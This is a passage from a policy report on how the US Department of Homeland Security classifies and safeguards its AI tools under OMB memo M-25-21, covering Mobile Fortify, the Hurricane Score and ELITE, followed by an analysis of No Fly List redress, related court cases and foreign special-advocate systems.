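M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, which the Biden administration issued in 2024. M-24-10, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, required minimum safeguards for AI that affected people's rights or safety. The Trump administration merged the rights and safety categories into one, "high-impact AI". It kept the chief AI officers, governance boards and public inventories, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace both memoranda to a decade of advocacy by civil society groups, companies and academics.

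M-25-21 dropped M-24-10's explicit requirement that agencies check whether a system performed worse for some demographic groups, as EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) points out. Agencies must still describe any data on protected groups and plan how to prevent unlawful discrimination, but they could now complete the whole assessment without comparing error rates between groups. Such a comparison was needed to measure the bias in Britain's police database software.

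### The "principal basis" test

Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact if an agency uses its output as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with legal or other substantial consequences for people's rights or safety. The memorandum lists uses that are presumed to qualify. In law enforcement, these include identifying suspects, matching faces, scoring individuals for risk and tracking vehicles over time. In immigration, they include assessing the risk posed by foreign nationals who want to enter or stay in the country. An official can set the presumption aside for a particular tool by writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must then publish a summary of the decision with its justification.

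OMB does not say how much weight an AI output must carry in a decision to count as a "principal" basis for it. It does say that AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. But in a footnote, OMB adds that AI can be part of a decision in one of the categories presumed to be high-impact without its output being a principal basis, and DHS relies heavily on this point. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, argues that the department avoids the high-impact label by saying that a person reviews the output, and that this defence is fallacious.

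The earlier example of screening 1,000,000 people supports her. In that example, an alert raised the odds that someone was really wanted by a factor of 900, and a careful reviewer raised them by a further factor of 9.5. The reviewer made the final decision, but the software had done most of the selecting, and the reviewer saw only people it had flagged.

The argument doesn't work for every tool. If a judge has already ordered someone's deportation, software that finds the person's address did not select that person. A practical test would be whether officers would have pursued the person without the software's output. An agency could apply this test to a sample of past cases from its own files.

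### Seven minimum practices

High-impact AI must meet seven requirements, several of which have a qualification attached.

| Practice | What the agency must do | Room for exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test for expected real-world results and plan how to reduce risks | Can test from outside if it has no access to the model |
| Impact assessment | Write down the purpose, expected benefit, data quality, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights; get an independent review; have an official sign to accept the risk | None stated |
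| Monitoring | Keep testing for failures and harm, including violations of civil rights | "Where feasible" |
| Training | Train and assess the people who use the output | Agency decides how often |
| Oversight and fail-safe | Provide suitable human oversight and a way to limit serious harm | Fail-safe only "when practicable" |
| Appeals | Give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal | "When appropriate" |
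| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, and use what they say | "Where appropriate" |

The independent reviewer works for the same agency and must not have helped develop the system, but may be on the team that runs it, so the review can fall short of an audit. The oversight requirement also doesn't specify that a person must check each output before officers act on it.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these practices for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must justify the waiver in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. Pilots are exempt if they are small and short and the chief AI officer certifies them, though the agency should still apply the practices where practicable and let people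 opt out where possible. Some exemption for pilots makes sense, since an agency may need a trial to learn how a tool performs in the field.

Agencies had 365 days to document that they complied. From 3 April 2026 they had to stop any high-impact use that didn't.

Agencies owe these duties only to the White House. The memorandum says that it creates no rights for the public, so a person detained after a match from an untested system can't sue over the missing test. It also doesn't cover national security systems, which have separate rules.

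### The January 2026 inventory

Federal law requires agencies to list their AI uses, and the DHS list has grown quickly. It had 67 entries in 2023 and 158 active ones in 2024, according to Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*. The January 2026 version had 238, including 86 for law enforcement, as Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports. DHS classified 55 of the 238 as high-impact.

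Of the department's active AI uses, 51 were high-impact and 108 were not. Another 46 were "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact", according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). The department had therefore exempted nearly half of the 97 active uses that were high-impact or presumed to be. For most of the 46, it said the tool merely supported a decision.

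DHS did much the same under the previous administration. According to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*, the department first classed 33% of its 2024 AI uses as affecting rights or safety, then downgraded several immigration tools, which left 20%. But the department's own count, in DHS (2024), was 39 of 158 active uses, or about 25%.

The share of AI uses classed as high-impact varies so much between agencies that the label seems to depend partly on who applies it. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* compares 23% at DHS with 36% at the Justice Department and 59% at Veterans Affairs. The health department classed only two of its nearly 450 uses as high-impact, although effects on human health are part of the definition. Agencies do different work, so the shares should differ somewhat, but outsiders can't tell how much of the difference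 comes from labelling.

### ELITE and the Oregon arrests

One of the 46 exemptions covers ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that uses generative AI to extract addresses from warrants and criminal records. DHS says ELITE is not high-impact because it only produces address data, which officers check before deciding what to do. A court case offers a rare chance to compare this exemption with what officers did.

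ICE officers testifying in an Oregon lawsuit over warrantless arrests described the tool differently. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports that one officer compared it to Google Maps. It plotted people with an "immigration nexus", which could mean any past contact with immigration authorities, even by someone who had since become a citizen. According to the court record, officers used it to find areas where many such people lived. Testimony also described its leads as generally "not accurate".

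In the operation central to the case, agents watched an apartment complex, ran number plates through a database and followed a van without confirming who was driving. On 27 February 2026 Judge Mustafa Kasubhai granted a preliminary injunction, finding that the plaintiffs would probably succeed in showing that ICE had made unlawful arrests, because officers had not properly assessed whether each person was likely to escape before officers could get a warrant.

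The ruling is preliminary and concerns the law of arrest, not M-25-21. But a map that helps officers decide which neighbourhood to watch does more than find the address of a person they already want. If officers elsewhere use ELITE in the same way, the department's reason for exempting it is hard to accept. One operation can't show that they do, but DHS could settle the question by sampling a few hundred arrests at random and publishing how many began with a name or place that ELITE supplied.

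### The July update

DHS left many safeguard fields unfinished in its January inventory. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department had filled in most of them when it posted an update in July, more than three months after the April deadline. M-25-21 required agencies to have the paperwork by 3 April but not to publish it by then, so the late posting doesn't prove that the safeguards were late. DHS should have switched off any tool that still lacked a safeguard that day, but outsiders can't check this from the inventory.

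Some tools were no longer classed as high-impact in the second version. CBP downgraded an identity app for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguards it had previously described. The missing reason appears to fall short of the rule that agencies publish one for each such decision. DHS did explain its decision on a visa database with facial recognition, saying that officers use it as an advanced search function and don't base decisions mainly on it.

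ICE moved its tool for capturing and analysing licence plates, operational since September 2025, back to pilot status, again without publishing a reason. The tool's safeguard fields had all been marked "in progress", and ICE deleted those entries too. ICE may have scaled the tool back. But if an agency can relabel a tool as a pilot after ten months of use, any system that misses the deadline can be exempted the same way, unless somebody checks that the pilot is small and short.

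In the update, ICE also disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been running since June 2025, although the January inventory had listed it as not yet deployed. TSA's "Answer Engine", a screening tool, was the only tool that DHS reclassified as high-impact. It went live on 11 June, and DHS entered "not applicable" for its appeal process. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that an error could take away someone's freedom to travel or lead to detention. M-25-21 requires appeals only "when appropriate", so DHS may not have needed a waiver to omit an appeal process.

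An appeal is also of little use to people who don't know about the AI. US Citizenship and Immigration Services, another part of DHS, uses software to flag asylum applications for closer scrutiny. According to *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026), the agency doesn't tell applicants about a flag, and its officers need special permission to raise the software's findings in an interview. An applicant with an innocent explanation for the flagged text may therefore never get to give it. The agency could reply that disclosure would teach fraudsters which phrases to avoid, but it could address most of that concern by asking about the suspicious passage without explaining how the software found it.

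### Hurricane Score

ICE lets some people live in the community under supervision while their immigration cases continue. From February 2019, an algorithm scored people in this programme from 1 to 5 on how likely they were to abscond. The inputs included a person's number of violations, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2024), based on a letter from the department's chief AI officer. Mackler adds that the inputs also included demographic information and the person's existing level of monitoring.

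That last input created a feedback loop. A high score could justify closer monitoring, and closer monitoring raised the next score. Suppose the score is a base amount $b$ for the person's own record plus a share $c$ of the current monitoring level $M$:

$$S_{\text{next}} = b + cM$$

Suppose also that officers set the monitoring level equal to the latest score. With $b=2$ and $c=0.5$, someone who starts unmonitored gets a score of 2, then 3, then 3.5, and ends up close to 4. In general the score settles at $b/(1-c)$, so here the loop doubles it even though the person has done nothing new. The real weights aren't public, so the real effect could be much smaller.

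The number of violations could have created a second feedback loop, much as police contacts did in Los Angeles. Closer supervision produces more violations, which then seem to justify the supervision. Somebody who misses 2% of check-ins will miss about one every four years if they are monthly, and about one a year if they are weekly.

Mackler presents the loop as a reason for meaningful human review. Audit would probably work better, because an officer who sees a score of 4 cannot know that it would have been a 2 without the monitoring. An auditor could follow the same people over time and look for scores that rose when only the monitoring had changed.

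The monitoring level might still have been a useful predictor. Officers may have watched some people closely because of facts the software didn't have, in which case removing the input would have made the score less accurate. It is hard to separate this explanation from the loop using past records, but ICE could do so with a trial that relaxed monitoring for a random group of people with middling scores and counted how many absconded.

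In its inventory entry for the *Hurricane Score*, DHS says the tool helped officers assess thousands of cases quickly and could reveal patterns they might miss by hand. That is a reasonable aim, and a good score could also have helped low-risk people get lighter supervision. Shah (2025), in *Five Findings from an Analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security's AI Inventory*, reports that DHS shut down some other AI programmes by the end of 2024 but kept this one. The inventory's July 2026 update listed it as retired.

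The April deadline may have contributed to the retirement, or the tool may not have worked well, as one outside expert guessed to FedScoop. The tool had run for about seven years. Retiring it doesn't correct any supervision level that officers set because of an inflated score, and M-25-21 doesn't require an agency to review past decisions when it withdraws a tool.

### How a Mobile Fortify scan works

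Mobile Fortify is a phone app that ICE and CBP agents use to identify people on the street. An agent photographs a person's face, fingerprints or identity document. The app sends the images to CBP's systems for checking travellers, where NEC's software looks for matching records. Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* explains that the app then returns possible matches with names, dates of birth and other details. People can't refuse a scan, even if they are US citizens, according to department documents reported in tportal's *Aplikacija izazvala pobunu*.

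DHS classed this app as high-impact. M-25-21 requires an impact assessment before an agency deploys such a system, but the one-year deadline in effect let ICE use the app before assessing it. ICE began using it on 20 May 2025, less than seven weeks after the memorandum came out, and the assessment was still unfinished in January 2026. In a copy of the January entry, DHS also lists testing, independent review, monitoring, the fail-safe and the appeal process as "in progress". DHS also says there that ICE did not train, test or evaluate the underlying models, and refers readers to CBP's entry.

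By the summer the entry had changed. According to EconoTimes, it now states that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established" but includes no monitoring results or error rate.

The app's privacy documentation was also limited. The department's preliminary analysis found that the app needed a privacy impact assessment, but privacy officers at ICE and CBP decided that existing documents were sufficient. The privacy group EPIC and other organisations criticise this decision in a letter (EPIC, 2025). One of the existing assessments covers an enforcement database that predates the app, and a database assessment is unlikely to address the questions that arise when an agent points a phone at a stranger.

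### Wrong matches and proof of citizenship

In early 2026, according to tportal, DHS said that the app used a high match threshold, searched only limited immigration databases and violated no constitutional rights. It also said that no court had banned or restricted the app. The department also cites faster identification as a benefit. A quick, correct match could spare someone a trip to a detention centre.

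Whether the threshold is high enough depends on how many photographs the app searches. The news site 404 Media reports about 200 million. Essex Police's live recognition software wrongly flagged about 1 in 57,000 passers-by when using a watchlist of 1,800, or about one false match per 100 million comparisons. At that rate, each search of 200 million photographs would return about two wrong people on average. To produce only one false match in 1,000 searches, the software would have to be about 2,000 times less likely to match two strangers. NEC's software may well achieve this with clear pictures, but agents take theirs on the street, and the public cannot know how well it handles those unless DHS publishes its test results.

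In at least one reported case, the app gave two different names for the same detained woman during a raid, and both were wrong, according to a January 2026 report by 404 Media. The agents could have noticed the error because the names conflicted, but a single wrong name would not have given them that warning.

The harm from a wrong match depends on what agents do with it. ICE officials have treated a match as definitive and could disregard a birth certificate that contradicts it, according to a report by three advocacy groups, summarised in Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues*. The groups oppose the programme, and their report doesn't establish how often agents do this.

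An agent can reasonably doubt a birth certificate, which normally has no photograph and could belong to somebody else. But even a correct face match shows only who a person is. The evidence of citizenship comes from the record linked to the match, which may be out of date if the person has since naturalised. Detroit's police cannot arrest anyone on a face match alone. A similar rule for immigration agents would require them to check the citizenship record and take the person's own documents seriously before detaining anybody.

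### The lawsuits over the app

Illinois and Chicago sued the federal government on 12 January 2026. They argue that scanning people in the country's interior exceeds the powers Congress gave DHS and violates privacy protections in the state constitution. Minnesota filed a similar suit, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*. Democrats in Congress introduced a bill to ban such apps except at official border crossings.

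The Illinois complaint alleges that agents had used Mobile Fortify more than 100,000 times and that DHS keeps the images for up to 15 years, regardless of age or citizenship. It also describes agents stopping two teenagers on bicycles near a high school. One said he was 16 and a citizen but didn't have his school ID with him. An agent asked a colleague, "Can you do facial?", and the colleague pointed a phone at the boy's face. Biometric Update's *ICE's expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy* contrasts this with CBP's scans of travellers, which citizens may decline.

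No court has yet made findings on these allegations. The Oregon ruling does contain findings, but they concern arrests, not the app's accuracy. None of these cases enforces M-25-21, because it gives the public no rights. Anyone who wants to challenge a scan therefore has to find another law that the agents broke, and a state government can afford to do that far more easily than a 16-year-old can.

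### Checks on the inventory itself

The DHS inspector general, an independent watchdog within the department, examined its AI governance in early 2025. The report praised several steps, such as the appointment of a chief AI officer, but made 20 recommendations, and DHS agreed with its analysis. Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025) reports that the department had never written a plan for carrying out its AI strategy. The department also had no formal process for validating what its agencies put in the inventory. Its civil rights office had drafted but not finished a framework for judging AI risks, according to Biometric Update's *DHS's compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*.

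The inspector general also found that DHS had left 66 AI uses out of its public reporting, including ICE's facial recognition. According to internal records that campaigners obtained through a lawsuit, ICE had about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23.

In 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, recommended that DHS verify the accuracy of its inventory entries. GAO lists that recommendation as open. In February 2026 GAO found that the new inventory contained the required information, which shows that DHS had completed the entries but not that they were accurate. The entry for the translation tool, for example, was wrong about whether anyone was using it.

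The DHS inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, began an audit on 4 February 2026 of how the department collects, shares and secures biometric data. CyberScoop's *DHS privacy probe will focus on biometric tracking by ICE, OBIM* reports that the audit starts with ICE and the office that manages the department's biometric databases. Cuffari declined to give a completion date, according to Federal News Network's *DHS IG auditing ICE hiring, use of biometric data* (2026). The audit's stated aim doesn't mention the accuracy of matches, which is the most important question about Mobile Fortify, so the audit may not answer it.

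Inspector General Cuffari told Congress in March 2026 that DHS was systematically obstructing his work. In a related complaint, his office said that officials had refused it direct access to a computer system. DHS disputes the complaint and says it supplied extracts of the data instead, to protect sensitive information. Extracts may be enough for many purposes, but they let the agency under examination choose what its auditors see. The White House also plans to cut the inspector general's budget and staff, and has acknowledged that this will limit audits, according to FedScoop's *DHS watchdog flags lagging mobile device security, management*.

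His office can still find things that would not appear in any inventory. In September 2026 it reported on the machines that compare air passengers' faces with their identity documents. Biometric Update's *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access to passenger ID images* reports that a vendor doing repairs and upgrades could copy images of passports and driving licences without TSA's knowledge, although in normal use the machines deleted the data quickly, as TSA had said.

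The department's own AI rules also changed that September. The new directive keeps a ban on using AI for improper large-scale surveillance, but it lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the bans. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* cites critics who say that such a waiver needs no independent review and never expires. A waiver must be consistent with government-wide policy, so M-25-21's yearly renewal should still apply to waivers of the seven practices. The surveillance ban is the department's own rule, and M-25-21 would not stop the officer from waiving it.

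### When an agency classifies its own systems

The inventory has still been useful to outsiders. It officially confirmed for the first time that NEC supplies Mobile Fortify, and it showed that ICE was scanning people with an app whose safeguards were unfinished. Reporters found the downgrades and deletions by comparing the January and July versions. Without an inventory, they would have needed leaks or lawsuits to learn this.

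It is much weaker as a check on the tools themselves. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that DHS and ICE have not met even the minimal transparency standards set by the Trump administration. Better compliance would help, but the agency would still decide which of its tools need safeguards, and a high-impact label means more work for the people who apply it. The public also learns least about the tools without the label. Bowman made this point about the July update, which removed the record of a downgraded system's earlier safeguards.

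DHS can fairly answer that its staff know the tools best and that applying the high-impact label too broadly would do harm. If every use presumed to be high-impact were labeled that way, the number of active uses needing full safeguards would rise from 51 to 97. Reviewers who should be testing face recognition would then spend half their time on document search and similar tools.

An outside check of the exemptions alone would avoid most of that burden. Suppose a team from the Government Accountability Office picked 20 of the 46 exempted uses at random and spent three days on each, or 60 working days in total, examining how officers actually used the output. If the team agreed with DHS on all 20, more than four wrong exemptions among the 46 would be unlikely, and the department's critics would need to focus on something other than the exemptions. If it disagreed on five or six, DHS would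 have good reason to review the rest, starting with the tools that help agents decide whom to arrest.

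## The US No Fly List and appeals against secret listings

The US government bars people on its No Fly List from flying to, from, within or over the United States. Officials, not AI, choose the names, but the list is relevant here because it is one of the longest-running tests of appeals against a secret security classification. Americans have been contesting it before agencies and in court since at least 2010.

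### From a nomination to a refused boarding

The No Fly List is part of the federal terrorist watchlist. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, published a report on the watchlist in January 2025. The board counted more than a million people in the main database, about 6,000 of them Americans, according to Just Security's *Oversight Board’s Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that the board has since shrunk to a single member.

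GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025) describes how a name gets onto the list. An intelligence agency or the FBI first nominates a person. Nominations involving international terrorism pass through the National Counterterrorism Center, which keeps the classified file, while the FBI alone handles purely domestic cases. The Threat Screening Center, which the FBI runs, then accepts or rejects the nomination.

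The ordinary standard for placing someone on the US terrorist watchlist is reasonable suspicion that they are engaged in terrorism, have been, or intend to be. For the No Fly List, the person must also pose a threat of attacking an aircraft, the US homeland or a US government facility abroad, or of committing another violent act of terrorism that they are capable of carrying out.

Reasonable suspicion is a low standard, well below "more likely than not". Officials can apply it correctly and still list somebody who has never planned any violence. An appeal limited to whether they met the standard can therefore uphold the listing of a harmless person.

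The automated step begins when somebody books a flight and the airline sends their full name, date of birth and gender to TSA, where software compares these details with the list. If the software finds a possible match, it blocks the boarding pass while staff compare further details. If they confirm the match, the airline must refuse to board the passenger. If 2.5 million people flew each day and the software wrongly matched one in a million of them to somebody on the list, it would block two or three innocent people a day, or about 900 a year, until staff cleared them.

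The No Fly List system can confuse a traveller with someone on the list, or correctly identify a traveller who shouldn't be on it. TSA can fix the first mistake without revealing secrets, by adding the traveller to its Cleared List and issuing a seven-digit number to enter when booking. To fix the second, someone has to re-examine the reasons for the listing, and the traveller can't help much without knowing those reasons.

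### The redress procedure, step by step

Travellers complain to the DHS Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP), which TSA runs. A complaint from an American on the No Fly List can go through seven steps.

1. The traveller applies, describes what happened and supplies proof of identity.
2. Staff check whether the watchlist had anything to do with it and, if so, whether the traveller is the person listed or only resembles that person. If it is the same person, the Threat Screening Center reviews the listing with the agency that made the nomination.
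3. DHS TRIP sends a letter. In most cases it does not say whether the traveller is on a watchlist. But US citizens and permanent residents whom an airline refused to board because of the No Fly List can learn that they are on it.
4. They can then ask why. The government provides an unclassified summary of its reasons where it thinks this is possible, so the summary may be partial or missing.
5. They can reply with evidence of their own.
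6. The TSA Administrator keeps them on the list, moves them to a lower tier, removes them, or sends the case back to the Threat Screening Center.
7. They can ask a federal appeals court to review that decision. The judges can read the classified file in private, but the traveller's lawyer normally can't.

Nobody independent of the government's security agencies sees the file before the last step. Foreigners without permanent residence, who make up over 99% of the watchlist, don't get the notice and reasons in steps three and four.

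### Few appeals, and many removals

GAO analysed roughly 20,000 inquiries that US citizens and permanent residents made to DHS TRIP between December 2021 and September 2023. Only 289 of them, about 1.5%, were related to the terrorist watchlist. Many of the other travellers had been randomly selected for screening.

| Outcome of the 289 inquiries | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No change to watchlist status | 171 | 59% |
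| Removed from the watchlist | 88 | 31% |
| Never on it, but mistaken for somebody who was | 21 | 7% |
| Moved to a lower tier | 9 | 3% |

Of the 268 applicants who were on the watchlist (excluding 21 mistaken identities), 97 (36%) were removed or downgraded. That is a high success rate for a procedure in which most applicants never learn what the government suspects. Some of the original listings may have been justified, since the person may have later cut ties with a suspect. But the Threat Screening Center is supposed to review Americans on the watchlist twice a year, so either those reviews missed many outdated listings or they weren't happening on time. GAO recommended that the center start monitoring whether the reviews happen on time.

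People who never apply may also have outdated listings. The 268 applicants were less than 5% of the Americans on the watchlist. Applicants probably had stronger cases than the rest, but if even 3% of the others deserved removal, that would be about 170 more people.

Very few people reached the later steps. Nine people asked why they were on the No Fly List, about five a year. By the end of the period, the government had moved one of them to a lower tier, and the other eight cases were still open. One person appealed to the TSA Administrator but stayed on the list.

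GAO recommended setting overall time limits for redress, including for these No Fly cases. By August 2025, the agencies had carried out only one of GAO's 24 recommendations on nominations and redress.

### What the lawsuits changed

Until 2015 the US government would not tell people, even citizens stranded abroad, whether they had been refused boarding because they were on the No Fly List. Thirteen people who had been refused boarding challenged this in a case usually called Latif v. Holder. Brown (2014), in *Latif et al v. United States Department of Justice et al*, ruled that the government's procedure violated their constitutional right to due process. The judge let the government design a new procedure, but required it to tell the plaintiffs whether they were on the list and give reasons they could answer.

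That October, the government told seven of the 13 that they were not on the list. The case had begun in 2010, so they had been in court for four years before they found out. In April 2015 the government extended the new procedure to other citizens and permanent residents.

Five of the remaining plaintiffs appealed because the government still withheld evidence and refused them a hearing, according to the ACLU's *Kashem, et al. v. Barr, et al*. The Ninth Circuit ruled against them in *Kashem v. Barr* (2019). It held that the No Fly criteria were not unconstitutionally vague merely because they require officials to predict a crime, and that they were clear enough when applied to what these plaintiffs had allegedly done. Using the three-factor test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court also found the new procedure sufficient for these plaintiffs, even though it did not give them full reasons,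 the underlying evidence or a live hearing.

American courts have required a better appeal for people who can't fly at all, but not for others on the watchlist, who can fly but are searched every time. Twenty-three citizens in the second group complained of long searches, detention at the border and similar treatment. In a *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2019), a federal judge in Virginia agreed that they had no adequate remedy, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 2021. It held that such delays and searches did not take away a liberty that the Constitution's due process clause protects.

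The third major case was about whether the government can end a lawsuit by taking the plaintiff off the list. Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, was in Sudan on business when FBI agents told him he was on the No Fly List. He says that they offered to help get him off it if he informed on members of his mosque in Portland, Oregon, and that he refused. He also alleges that the United Arab Emirates later detained him for 106 days at the FBI's request. He was unable to fly home and stayed in Sweden until February 2015.

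The government removed Fikre from the list in 2016 and argued that his case was now moot, meaning a court had nothing left to decide. It promised not to put him back based on "currently available information". The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), because the promise didn't rule out listing him again if he did the same things in future. Howe (2024), in *Supreme Court rules No Fly List dispute can go forward*, explains the concern that a defendant could otherwise stop the challenged conduct, wait for the court to dismiss the case, and start again.

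The justices did not decide whether the FBI had treated Fikre lawfully. Two of them wrote separately that the government need not disclose classified information to show that a case is moot. The ruling has helped at least one other plaintiff. In August 2025 another appeals court revived a former airman's claim over his past listing, according to Law360's *Federal Bureau of Investigation, et al., Petitioners v. Yonas Fikre*.

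The ACLU told the Supreme Court that the government had repeatedly removed people from the list at strategic points in their lawsuits to avoid a ruling. It identified 40 citizens and residents who had sued, and said the government had kept some or all of its reasons secret from all of them. The timing could also have an innocent explanation. According to GAO, when someone who has already applied for redress sues, the Threat Screening Center gives the relevant agencies ten days to send any updates on the case. A fresh look at an old file will sometimes lead to a removal. An auditor with security clearance could tell the two explanations apart by checking whether new facts had entered each file before the removal. Either way, it looks bad that a lawsuit triggers a ten-day deadline when ordinary redress applications have no overall deadline.

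### Lawyers who can see the secret evidence

In Britain and Canada, security-cleared lawyers called special advocates see the government's secret evidence and challenge it at a closed hearing on behalf of the affected person.

Britain introduced special advocates in 1997 for deportation cases and later extended them to other kinds of case. A special advocate can argue that a source is unreliable, or that the government could safely disclose more. The main weakness is that after reading the secret file, the advocate generally can't discuss the case with the person without permission. If the file places a man at a meeting in Leeds on 4 March, the advocate can't ask him where he was that day without permission, so he may have an alibi and not know to offer it.

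In 2009 Britain's highest court partly addressed this problem. It ruled that people under control orders, which imposed curfews and other restrictions on terrorism suspects, must be told enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions. The government then revoked one suspect's order instead of disclosing more. The public can't judge whether that was a success because it doesn't know whether he was dangerous.

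Canada adopted special advocates in 2008, after its Supreme Court struck down an earlier procedure for detaining and deporting foreigners on secret evidence. Once the advocates have read the secret file, they can speak to the person if the judge allows it. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that the person must always receive a minimum amount of information. Canada's no-fly law doesn't provide for special advocates, but when two men appealed, the judge appointed security-cleared lawyers anyway. He upheld both listings in 2022. Under the no-fly law, a person automatically comes off the list if the minister doesn't decide on their removal request by a set deadline.

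The United States also has a version of the special advocate, in a court that had no cases for 30 years. The Congressional Research Service's *The Alien Terrorist Removal Court* explains that Congress created the court in 1996 and that the Chief Justice picks its five judges. Vladeck's *239. The Alien Terrorist Removal Court* says the aim was to give the government real judicial review of a deportation while keeping the evidence secret. A judge first decides in private whether there is probable cause. At a public hearing, the government must then show that the person is more likely than not a terrorist under the statute, and provide an unclassified summary of the secret evidence, according to Axios' *Trump DOJ's new deportation path* (2026). If the judge lets a case against a permanent resident continue without an adequate summary, the law provides a security-cleared lawyer to challenge the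 evidence in private.

The first case concerned Nazira Haji Zada, a 47-year-old permanent resident from Afghanistan. The government had held her without charge since 28 July 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Activates Long-Unused Deportation Court* (2026). Human Rights Watch also objects that the court's rules don't allow challenges to unlawfully obtained evidence. In August the chief judge cancelled a hearing on her release. By then the government's handling of classified evidence was in dispute, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026). The case was over by mid-September, according to Dawgert and Vladeck's *The Latest from the Alien Terrorist Removal Court* (2026), and one case this short is little evidence of how well the procedure works.

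Congress was willing to let a security-cleared lawyer test secret evidence on behalf of a suspected terrorist facing deportation, but a citizen on the No Fly List has no right to such a lawyer. Deportation is usually worse than a flight ban, which may justify some difference. Cost can't be the reason, because at about five No Fly requests a year and 100 hours of work on each, the government would need roughly a quarter of one lawyer's time.

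### The UN Ombudsperson

UN sanctions on people linked to Al-Qaida and ISIL freeze their money and ban them from travelling abroad. A Security Council committee keeps the list, and the evidence often comes from intelligence services that don't want to share it. Since 2010 an independent Ombudsperson has examined requests to come off the list.

The Ombudsperson spends about four months gathering information from governments, then about two months discussing the case with the person, often including an interview. The Ombudsperson then sends the committee a report with a recommendation, based on whether there is enough information now for a "reasonable and credible basis" for the listing. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the person comes off the list unless every member of the committee agrees to keep them on it, or a member refers the matter to the full Security Council.

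By 2018, about three-quarters of the requests that had gone through the full process had succeeded, removing about 50 people and 28 companies or other organisations from the list. One of those people was Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the committee had listed in October 2001. He came off the list in 2012. In 2013, the European Union's highest court ruled that the EU should not have kept his assets frozen, because the authorities had not backed up any of their allegations against him with evidence.

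The Ombudsperson's success rate is about twice the 36% for Americans who were really on the watchlist. The comparison isn't fair, because governments added many names to the UN list in a hurry after September 2001, and some of those people had been on it for a decade when the office opened. The more useful difference is that an outsider examines the UN cases, meets the person and makes a recommendation that is hard to overrule. But the office can't force a government to hand over intelligence, and past Ombudspersons have complained that being employed on consultant contracts leaves them without proper institutional independence.

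### Does notice warn real suspects?

The US government normally refuses to say whether someone is on the watchlist, because disclosure could help suspects avoid detection and destroy evidence, according to official documents that GAO cites. It also has to refuse people who are not on the list, because if officials told all of them so, anyone who got no answer would know that they were listed.

Secrecy is a weak reason for refusing to confirm that someone is on the No Fly List, because being denied boarding already reveals most of the secret. A suspect can test whether he is listed by buying a ticket and trying to board. Official confirmation would give him little new information, and it would let an innocent person start an appeal.

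The argument is better for the lower tiers, where people can still fly but go through extra screening. One airport search could easily be random, but repeated searches are more revealing. Suppose that 1% of ordinary passengers are searched at random and people in these tiers are searched every time. Each search then multiplies by 100 the odds that a traveller is on the list. If 6,000 out of 340 million Americans were in these tiers, the chance would be about 0.2% after one search, 15% after two in a row and 95% after three. These figures ignore mistaken identity, but they suggest that secrecy mostly hides the listing from suspects who rarely fly. A real plotter also has other reasons to think the government is watching him, so he would need fewer searches to be sure.

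Secrecy about the reasons is much easier to defend. A summary that mentions a conversation in a car could identify the only other person in the car. That is a good reason to leave the conversation out, or to show it only to a cleared lawyer, but not to withhold the rest of the file.

The government could test how much harm it does to tell people they are on the No Fly List, because it has been confirming this to some Americans since 2015. An inspector with security clearance could compare the conduct of those people over the following year with that of similar people who were not told. The results would be rough because so few people receive reasons, but the agencies have not published even a simple count.

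### When the secret reason is a score

When a listing is based on an informant's report, the listed person has an allegation to answer. If the informant says he gave money to a banned group, he can deny it or show where the money went. A model's score may be high because of a combination of trips, phone contacts and addresses, none of them suspicious alone, in which case there may be no allegation for him to answer.

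A score alone is also hard to reconcile with the existing watchlisting rules, which require specific information about the person and don't accept a hunch. An official who writes only that "the model gave him 75" hasn't stated a fact about the man that anyone could check, and should have to find one before nominating him.

Suppose a simple model adds 30 points for calls to a suspect's number, 25 for a trip to a conflict zone and 20 for sharing an address with a suspect, and flags anybody with 60 or more. A man who meets all three criteria scores 75. If he moved into the flat after the suspect had left, his correct score is 55 and the system should not have flagged him. A summary such as "has links to known suspects" wouldn't help him find the error. He needs to know which address the model used, but not how many points it added.

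The listed person should receive the facts about himself that raised the score, except any that would expose a source. He should also learn that a model was involved and what it was meant to predict. A special advocate should get the rest, including the weights, the cut-off and the test results, and be able to rerun the model with corrected facts. This would also work for a model that learned from data and doesn't assign fixed points to each fact.

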